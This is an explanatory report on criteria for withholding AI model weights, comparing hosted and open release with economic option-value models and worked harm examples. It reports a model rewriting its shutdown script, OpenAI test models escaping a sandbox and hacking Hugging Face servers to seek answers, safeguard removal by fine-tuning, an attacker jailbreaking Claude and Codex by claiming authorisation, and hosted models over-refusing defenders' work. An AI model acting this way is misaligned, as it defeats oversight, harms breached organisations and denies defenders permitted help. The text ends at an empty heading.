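# Criteria and capability thresholds for withholding AI model weights

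## What is decided when a developer releases or withholds weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. During training, a computer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through the model and keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Large models have from a hundred billion weights to a trillion or more. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored as a set of files that are easy to copy.

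A developer with a finished model must decide who may hold its weight files. Some developers offer a hosted model, keeping the files on their own servers and letting people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send the model requests). Others release an open-weight model, putting the files online for anyone to download and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, outsiders can therefore adapt the model but not rebuild it from scratch. Withholding means not publishing the weights, whether or not the developer offers the model as a hosted service. As models have gained abilities that would help a hacker or a weapon-maker, developers and governments have begun to ask how capable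 a model must be before its weights should stay private.

### What a download allows

A person who has the weights can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer cannot see what they ask it. Hardware limits who can do this at home. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 GB for the model of that name, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, and few home computers come near that. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied open weights under a presidential order, noted in 2024 that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work.

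Someone who has the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples, such as legal documents or text in a language that the original data barely covered. Other techniques need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. These techniques all take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

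Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Researchers have built models whose safeguards withstand thousands of steps of further training. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that removing even these safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

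Once someone skilled has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the altered copy, people without that skill can download it. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### What the developer gives up

Most of what a host does to prevent misuse depends on its position between the user and the model. It can run separate programs that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. In November 2026, Concordia AI published tests of a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Such filters run on the provider's servers. A developer can publish similar ones with the weights,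 but users can leave them out.

A host can also ask customers for identification, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, and usually cannot trace a harmful use back to anyone. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as altered copies on public sites or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, but concede that these do not fully make up for the lost visibility.

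A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to repair or recall every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that soon had over three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does little to stop someone who has kept a copy. The French company Mistral has also distributed a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing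 system with no central server to shut down.

After releasing weights, the developer still has its licence terms, but users may not follow them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Hosted models are also far from secure. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and where the host offers fine-tuning, they can use it to override safeguards. But a host can respond once it discovers an attack, which a developer cannot do for weights it has already released.

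### The options

Full publication and complete secrecy are the ends of a range, and a developer has at least six options along it.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone | Offer new versions and advice |
| Delay publication | Nobody or a limited group at first, later anyone | Everything, until the day of publication |
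| Publish a weaker or altered version | Anyone, for that version | Control the original model fully |
| Host only | Anyone who accepts the terms | Filter, monitor, ban, update, withdraw |
| Give access to vetted users | People the developer has checked | The same, with fewer people to watch, so long as the weights stay on its servers |
| Deploy nowhere | Nobody outside the company | Everything, unless someone steals the files |

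Developers can combine these options. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners tried it first, wider access and the API followed, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes the delay as two additional weeks of safety evaluation. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Two weeks is still short compared with an estimate quoted by NTIA, that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

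Altering a model to make it safe to publish is difficult. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Users can also look up the missing information and give it to the model. Publishing a model that is weaker overall does not solve the problem either, since it may be nearly as capable as a stronger model in a dangerous subject. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's pre-release tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

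In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so a model may be approved for one but not the other. Much of the argument for waiting to publish is that a developer can release the weights of a hosted model later, but cannot return a model to hosted-only access once its weights are public.

### Four areas of danger

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four areas of risk in DeepSeek's policy as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most of the debate about withholding weights concerns the same four.

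A model could contribute to a cyberattack by finding unknown flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them, which would let less skilled people carry out such attacks. It could help with a chemical or biological weapon by guiding someone without specialist training through design and production, including what to do when a step fails. It could manipulate people on a large scale by producing persuasive or deceptive messages in quantities no human staff could match, and without the identifying marks that a host can attach. Loss of control would mean that a model acted against its operators' wishes and they could no longer reliably steer it, modify it or switch it off.

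Loss of control needs no malicious user, so a model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive but shows no inclination to do so and one that is both able and inclined (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Tse and colleagues, however, leave loss of control out of the risks they assess because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting the model does. The shutdown test gives some reason to doubt this, since the provider's filters cut the behaviour by more than two thirds, but that is one test of one model.

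### Capability thresholds, marginal risk and residual risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in a dangerous area at which a developer or government changes what it permits. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. Residual risk is the risk that remains after applying every safeguard that still works once the model is released.

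These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A developer has promised to hold a special review before publishing any model that completes at least 50 of 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks. It tests a new model with the safeguards removed, and the model completes 60, which crosses the capability threshold. The best model already available for download completes 55, so the marginal risk is the harm made possible by the extra 5 break-ins, which may be small. On the developer's own website, with filters and account checks running, a would-be attacker could get the new model to complete only 3. The residual risk of hosting therefore corresponds to those 3 break-ins. The residual risk of publication corresponds to about 60, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can cheaply fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

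These are test scores, and real-world harm would also depend on how many people attempted break-ins and how well their targets had prepared. But the example shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a developer releases the weights. A developer that considers only the threshold holds this model back for review, while one that considers only marginal risk may well publish it. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk but still warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. Small increases in capability also add up. If four more releases follow, each completing five more break-ins than the last, the best downloadable model will complete 80, even though no single release improved much on the one before.

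### The price of withholding

Keeping weights private has drawbacks. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not expose, and outsiders find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot inspect. With a downloaded model, a hospital or bank can keep its records on its own premises. Public bodies, nonprofits and small companies can build on a model they could never afford to train, which also reduces a few large firms' control of the market. Communities can adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect, and can keep using it whatever the provider later decides. Cybersecurity defenders can search their own systems for flaws without depending on a closed provider; GLM-5.3 already powers a scanning service of this kind, OpenVuln, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited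 for-Is Here* (2026). Hosting and vetted access preserve some of these benefits, mainly outside scrutiny and wider use, but do not make users independent of the provider. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

Developers did not have to settle the trade-off while open-weight models were much weaker than closed ones. In 2025 the developers of leading closed models reported that their models were approaching the danger thresholds they had set, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind. By August 2026 GLM-5.3, which anyone with the hardware could download, had matched closed flagship models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of ability, according to IT之家.

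## How strongly does irreversibility argue for waiting?

A developer who is unsure about publishing weights can withhold them now and publish later, but cannot recall them once they are published. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly about forests, roads and factories. They use the term "option value" for the extra worth of a choice that keeps a later decision open while the decision-maker learns more. Their work supports waiting, but only under certain conditions.

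### Option value in economics

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a society should destroy something it cannot restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner who does not know what the forests will be worth in future might compare the average of their possible values with the benefits of the road. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the planner is not averse to risk.

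*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the reason in a two-period model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide in the second period, when its value will be known. Let D be the second-period benefit of having developed the land and P the benefit of having preserved it, both uncertain today. A planner who waits will pick whichever turns out larger, and so expects E[max(D, P)], the average of the better outcomes. A planner who decides today can expect only max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. E[max(D, P)] is never smaller than max(E[D], E[P]), and it is larger whenever learning D and P might change the planner's decision.

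The same reasoning applies to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings in revenue worth $1,100 today, a net gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386. Building now gives up the option to wait, and Pindyck counts the value of that option as part of the cost of the factory. He and Avinash Dixit developed this approach in a 1994 book that became the standard reference.

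*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the 1974 result. When a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, its benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker can learn about them, waiting can be the best course even if it has disadvantages. Economists dispute how far this extends to choices of degree, such as how much land to clear, but publishing a particular set of weights is close to all-or-nothing. How much is lost by waiting still matters. If Pindyck's factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year of lost revenue would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

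### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has finished a model whose open release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it in either period causes harm worth 150. The model brings no benefit and does no harm while the developer withholds it.

Releasing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5, so a developer that had to decide once and for all would release. Suppose instead that it waits one period, finds out for certain whether the model is dangerous, and releases only if it is safe. It loses the first period's benefit but has a 90 percent chance of collecting the second's, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for releasing now.

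Economists measure option value in two ways. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two measures differ, although Fisher treats them as equivalent. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, this is 9, because a developer that waited and learned nothing would do best not to release, and would end with 0. The relevant measure for a developer deciding whether to publish is Dixit and Pindyck's, which also subtracts what the developer gives up by not acting now, leaving 9 − 5 = 4.

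Real tests can miss danger. If testing during the waiting period detects a dangerous model only half the time, there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, passes the test and is released. That release would do 150 of harm and bring 10 of benefit, a net loss of 140, so waiting is worth 9 − 0.05 × 140 = 2. Releasing immediately is worth 5, so it is the better choice. If testing detects a dangerous model with probability s, waiting is worth 9 − 14(1 − s), which equals 5 when s is about 71 percent. If the test also wrongly flags one safe model in five, the break-even detection rate rises to about 84 percent.

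Waiting can also be worthwhile because defences improve. Suppose the developer learns nothing about the model, but others use the delay to prepare for it, so that a dangerous release would do less harm in the second period. Waiting and then releasing beats releasing now only if defenders cut the harm by more than two thirds in a single period, from 150 to below 50. If nobody learns anything and no defences improve, the developer has given up a benefit of 10 and faces the same gamble as before.

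Fisher likewise argues, in general terms, that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn more later. A forum essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, also allows for the possibility that the action itself will do more good later.

In the example, with a perfect test, option value changes the decision from releasing to waiting only if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 7 and 13 percent. Above that range, releasing now has negative value, so a calculation that ignores option value already rules it out. Below it, releasing now is better than waiting for the test. Nobody can estimate the chance that a new AI model is dangerous to within six percentage points, so that estimate is likely to matter more than the correction for irreversibility.

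There is some evidence of this from forests. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of Costa Rica. The study found that option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to people in other countries. The OECD found too few other studies to tell whether this holds generally.

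### What a developer can learn by waiting

The example assumes that information arrives during the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a powerful and risky technology gradually. They similarly assume that knowledge of the dangers comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning," points out that much depends on it, and asks what follows if harms come to light only through use.

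In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a danger equals the rate of adoption. If society adopts the technology at 30 percent of the possible scale, it has a 30 percent chance of discovering a real danger before the next decision. If nobody adopts it, society learns nothing. Gans finds that society should generally adopt quickly as long as it can undo the adoption, even if the planner expects a small loss at first, because what society learns is worth that loss. If adoption is irreversible, the case for caution returns, and for some levels of risk the best course is to adopt partially and observe the results.

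Gans's objection applies to a developer that withholds a model entirely and waits for understanding to improve. It applies much less to one that hosts the model, because that developer can learn from real use and stop it if necessary. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build a regulatory scheme on this idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator first requires a trial on a limited number of users, then decides between general release and withdrawal. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before deploying it more widely.

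Guerreiro and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that the only way to deal with such risks was "to ship product and learn". That advice suits a hosted product, which the company can withdraw if it discovers problems, but not open weights.

Hosting a model does not show its developer what people would build after stripping out the safeguards, or how many would do so. Developers can learn some of this from weaker open-weight models already in circulation, where a mistake does less harm. Some harms also take years to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues account for this by modeling early results as a noisy guide to long-run harm, so that some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial.

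### How waiting becomes permanent

Hosting also reduces the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that hosting the example model keeps 4 of the 10 units of benefit in each period, and that the host's safeguards reduce the harm to almost nothing. This assumption favors hosting, since users do get around safeguards. Suppose also that the test still catches only half of dangerous models. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10 percent to a little over 5 percent. Releasing it for the second period is then worth about 2 units, while continuing to host it is worth 4. The developer does best to host in both periods, for a total of 8 units, compared with 5 from releasing now.

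This developer waited in order to decide whether to publish, but it never publishes. It would release after a clean result only if the test caught more than five of every eight dangerous models. With a weak test, the developer can still publish but has no reason to. A company's private incentives also discourage publishing, because it earns money from hosting the model and would face competitors running that same model once the weights were public.

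The standard of proof can also make the delay endless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect investment to change this in the foreseeable future. If he is right, a developer that promises to wait for proof of safety will in effect never release the weights. In the example, however, the developer does not need proof. A test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models gives waiting a value of 6.2, and the developer can publish after a clean result while accepting a chance of about 2 percent that the model is dangerous.

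A pause in releasing weights can last for years or end within weeks. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI released no open-weight language models between GPT-2 in 2019 and the gpt-oss models in August 2025. The gpt-oss models were new, not ones the company had kept private in between. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A developer that wants its delay to be temporary could set a date for reconsidering and say beforehand what evidence would lead it to publish.

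### What delay can cost

Benefits lost by waiting cannot be recovered either. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. If a hospital needs a model on its own premises this year and cannot get one, releasing the weights later will not restore the benefits it missed.

The OECD discusses a similar conflict over climate policy. Some people argued for postponing emission controls until the science improved, because society could not recover money spent on controls that proved unnecessary. But warming continued during the delay, and society could not reverse that either. When acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences, irreversibility alone is not enough to choose between them, and one has to compare the size of the losses.

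The two-period example counts the benefit lost while the developer waits, but not any lasting damage from the delay. If hospitals and small companies commit to a closed provider in the meantime, fewer of them will switch when the weights are released. If this halved the second-period benefit from 10 to 5, waiting would be worth only 4.5 even with a perfect test, slightly less than releasing now. Releasing now becomes the better choice once the second-period benefit falls below about 5.6.

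Irreversibility also comes in degrees, as the forum essay points out. The OECD gives the example of a cleared forest, which may grow back looking similar but with different ecological features. Published weights can't be recalled, but the harm they can do may shrink. A model becomes less useful to an attacker once software maintainers have fixed the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a pathogen probably stay dangerous for longer, since vaccines and laboratory controls take more time to put in place than a software patch. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others.

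The advantage of waiting also shrinks if similar weights are about to appear anyway. Pindyck notes that the risk of a competitor's entry reduces the value of waiting, and Özcan and colleagues report that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months. If another developer soon publishes an equally dangerous model, or someone steals the weights, withholding only delays the harm. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare. Meanwhile, the option to publish loses value, because fewer people want a model once newer ones are better.

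### How writers on AI release use the argument

Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that publishes open-weight models, makes its own version of the argument in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because release is irreversible, the company proposes widening access in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. It argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes, and that new evidence may then justify opening the weights.

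This version meets the conditions that the economics imposes. The company notes that defenders prepare by working with capable models, so a model that nobody outside the company can use would do little to help them. It also recognises that each expansion of access gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Its answer is to give access first through vetting and monitored hosting, and to move through the stages quickly enough that what defenders learn stays relevant.

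Irreversibility is a good reason to test carefully before release, but it does not by itself justify waiting, and other writers rely on it too heavily. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that because a developer cannot undo an open release, everything it does before release matters more. A developer with a fixed release date could follow that advice without any delay. To justify waiting, one would also have to show that another month of testing would reveal something the last month did not, or that somebody would be better defended by the end of it.

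People can also appeal to keeping options open to argue either for delaying regulation or for delaying release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A government that waits keeps its choice of rules open, but developers remain free to publish weights in the meantime, and a later rule against release would come too late for those weights. Temporarily restricting publication preserves the choice about the weights, but the restriction may outlast the reason for it.

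## Should the threshold for open weights be lower than for a hosted model?

A developer may find a model safe enough to host but too dangerous to release with open weights. Tse and colleagues use the same red lines for both kinds of release, where a red line is a level of risk that a developer or government says must not be reached. But they require a wider safety margin for open-weight models, meaning a larger gap between a model's estimated residual risk and the red line. In their framework, an open-weight model therefore crosses a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model would.

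### Why the same capability carries more risk

A host can judge a model with its safeguards in place, while a developer that publishes the weights has to judge what the most capable user could get out of them. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to groups with the money and expertise of an AI company. A host can exclude some of these users, but published weights are available to all of them, and the least skilled can download copies that others have already altered.

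Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. If that continues, publishing a model instead of hosting it will add more risk with each new generation.

A host can also retire a model, whereas published weights stay in use, and people keep finding ways to do more with them. Programmers write better software that lets a model run commands and correct its own mistakes. Computing also gets cheaper. The largest open-weight models are still expensive to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues think this expense concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced attackers for now. Further training can add skills as well as remove refusals. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can use such training to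 make open-weight models more useful for their purposes than closed ones.

A test on the day of release understates what the model will eventually be able to do, so the developer has to add an allowance for later improvement. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy made a limited allowance in case the weights were stolen, counting abilities that further training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Published weights call for a larger allowance because far more people will work on them, using techniques not yet invented. Nobody can estimate that allowance precisely, which is another reason for a wide margin.

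### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards would cause an expected 100 units of harm a year. A host that blocks 95 percent of this harm allows 5 units a year, or 2.5 in total if it withdraws the model after six months. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the total is 300 units, which is 120 times as much. The safeguards account for a factor of 20 and the longer period of use for a factor of 6.

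The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Harm if hosted | Harm if open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 | 300 | 120 |
| The host blocks 99 percent | 0.5 | 300 | 600 |
| The host blocks only 50 percent | 25 | 300 | 12 |
| The host keeps the model online for three years | 15 | 300 | 20 |
| The host blocks 50 percent and keeps the model online for three years | 150 | 300 | 2 |
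| Better tools and training raise the yearly harm by half each year | 2.5 | 475 | 190 |
| Defences halve the harm every six months | 2.5 | 98 | 39 |

Improving defences can offset the extra harm from an open model's longer life, but not the extra harm from its lack of a host's safeguards. Even if defenders made the model harmless after six months, it would already have done 50 units of harm as an open model, 20 times as much as it would have done if hosted.

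How far the capability threshold for publishing a model should be below the threshold for hosting it depends on how steeply harm rises with capability, so a 120-fold difference in harm does not mean that the threshold should be 120 times lower. Suppose the developer accepts at most 10 units of expected harm from any one model. It could then host a model that would do 400 units a year without safeguards, but could publish only one that would do about 3.3. If every 20 points on a 100-point capability test multiplied the harm by ten, the threshold for publishing would be about 42 points below the threshold for hosting. If every 2 points did so, perhaps because the model had just become able to complete a step that had stopped most attackers, the thresholds would be only about 4 points apart, a difference too small for many tests to detect reliably.

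### One threshold or two

A developer's policy can set separate thresholds for publishing and hosting, for instance publishing only models that score below 40 and hosting only those that score below 80. DeepSeek's separate approvals for hosting and publishing would allow such a rule. Alternatively, a policy can set a single capability threshold and require certain safeguards for any model that crosses it.

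*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy with a single threshold for open and hosted models, from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. When a model reaches G42's threshold for biological threats or offensive hacking, the company must apply the level of safeguards designed for models that need "focused monitoring". Safeguards at the next level up must withstand sophisticated jailbreak attempts. If G42 applied the monitoring requirement strictly, it could host a model that reached the threshold but could not release its weights. Separate thresholds for hosting and open weights would have the same result.

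The two designs lead to the same decisions only if the single line is low enough. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that would do more than 100 units of harm a year without them. In the example, a hosted model just above the line does about 2.5 units of harm, while an open-weight model just below it does almost 300 and the policy requires nothing of its developer. To close this gap, the developer has to put the single line where a model becomes unacceptable without any safeguards, which is also the publishing threshold in a two-line policy.

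A single-line policy has to count only safeguards that still work after release. If a developer can satisfy it by supplying a filter with the weights, dangerous models will get through, because users can leave the filter out. One advantage of this policy over two fixed lines is that if researchers invent safeguards that survive fine-tuning, developers can publish more capable models without anyone renegotiating the thresholds.

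### When hosted safeguards fail

The 120-fold figure assumes that hosts stop most misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) provides some support for this, describing tests by Scale AI that used 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44 percent of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16 percent of the time, and the best two less than 1 percent. If real attackers succeeded no more often than these prompts did, the host in the example would block at least 84 percent of the harm, and the ratio would be at least about 38.

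Real attackers may fare much better, because they can reword a request until it works. The malware analysts at OALABS obtained the logs of one low-skilled attacker who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The logs document break-ins at 14 or more companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The attacker described everything as an authorised security test. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, Codex flagged one policy violation and Claude nine. The attacker was using older models, which may have been more compliant than current ones. Even so, the case counts against Saxe's view that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the hosts watch for abuse.

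If a host's safeguards blocked nothing, the host could limit harm only by withdrawing the model, and the ratio would fall to 6. A temporary failure would have a smaller effect. If attackers defeated every safeguard for one of the six months, the hosted model would do about 10 units of harm, and the open one would still do 29 times as much. Theft could matter more. A 10 percent chance that thieves published the weights on the first day would raise the expected harm from hosting to about 32 units and cut the ratio to about 9.

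These failures narrow the gap between the two thresholds by lowering the threshold for hosting. With a limit of 10 units, a host that blocks 95 percent of the harm could offer a model that would do 400 units a year without safeguards, while a host that blocks only half could offer one that would do 40. The threshold for open weights is still 3.3. A developer that points to weak hosted safeguards therefore gives a reason to be stricter about hosting, but doesn't show that publishing the weights is any safer.

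### Defenders whom hosted models refuse

A stronger reason to raise the threshold for publishing is that open weights help defenders, including some whose requests hosted models refuse. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on a set of problems in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model library, to look for the answers.

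Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and its staff wanted AI models to help reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it first tried commercial hosted models. Analysing the log meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models that largely refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

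*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) says that safeguards designed for the general public hinder defenders, and the security company Cisco Talos uses the case to illustrate this. Bianco says that switching models delayed the response, although Hugging Face reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, but wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

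The same incident also supports a lower threshold for open weights. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters. OpenAI could also deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which would have achieved little if copies had been public.

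*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found similar refusals among 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused or only vaguely answered 12.2 percent of the requests. The rate was 34.3 percent for analysing malware and 43.8 percent for hardening a system against attack, but zero for reading logs. Requests that mentioned authorisation were refused more often than others, and when the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The attacker in the OALABS logs constantly claimed authorisation and was seldom refused, while Claude refused several requests from OALABS when the company tried to build a tool for examining those logs.

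More recent accounts come mostly from security companies. TechTarget describes an exercise at ExtraHop, where many models refused to investigate a known Windows flaw when the request named it. Most complied once staff described the same problem as unusual network traffic, but one major model refused every version. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. Sacks was arguing against limits on American models at the time.

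Hosts can reduce the problem without publishing weights by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. But InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that even vetted specialists get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Smaller firms may not have been vetted when an attack comes. *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (Сизов, 2026) describes this difficulty after a break-in at the coding service OpenCode. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face attack, argues on the SANS training institute's website that a process for requesting exceptions cannot replace an open-weight model that the defenders have already tested.

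How far this should raise the threshold depends on how much more harm defenders can prevent with open weights than with a hosted model. In the worked example, they would have to prevent about 297 more units of harm to make up the difference. That is possible in computer security, because repairing a flaw protects users against every attacker, including those using other models. But defenders already have earlier open-weight models, and Hugging Face managed with one of them, GLM-5.2. A developer deciding whether to publish a more capable model should therefore count only what the new model would let defenders do that existing ones don't.

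## Should a model be judged by its absolute danger or by what it adds?

If a developer should count only the benefit a new model adds for defenders, it can likewise count only the danger the model adds for attackers. By that standard, publishing a dangerous model seems acceptable as long as people can already download equally dangerous ones. The alternative is to limit a model's absolute danger, regardless of which other models are available.

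### What a threshold can measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry group, describes four kinds of threshold, including compute and risk thresholds. A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training. It is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct measure, but AI has no comparable record of failures to estimate the risk from.

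Developers most often use capability thresholds, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen, because testing for an ability is easier than estimating a risk. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that ability is only a proxy for risk, and that a capability threshold does not specify how likely or severe the harm would be.

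Under an outcome threshold, the developer describes a catastrophe and a way of causing it, then tests whether the model would "uniquely enable" it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Meta policy that rated a model critical only if the attack would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, both could avoid a critical rating under this uniqueness requirement, since an attacker could use either.

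### Four rules for one model

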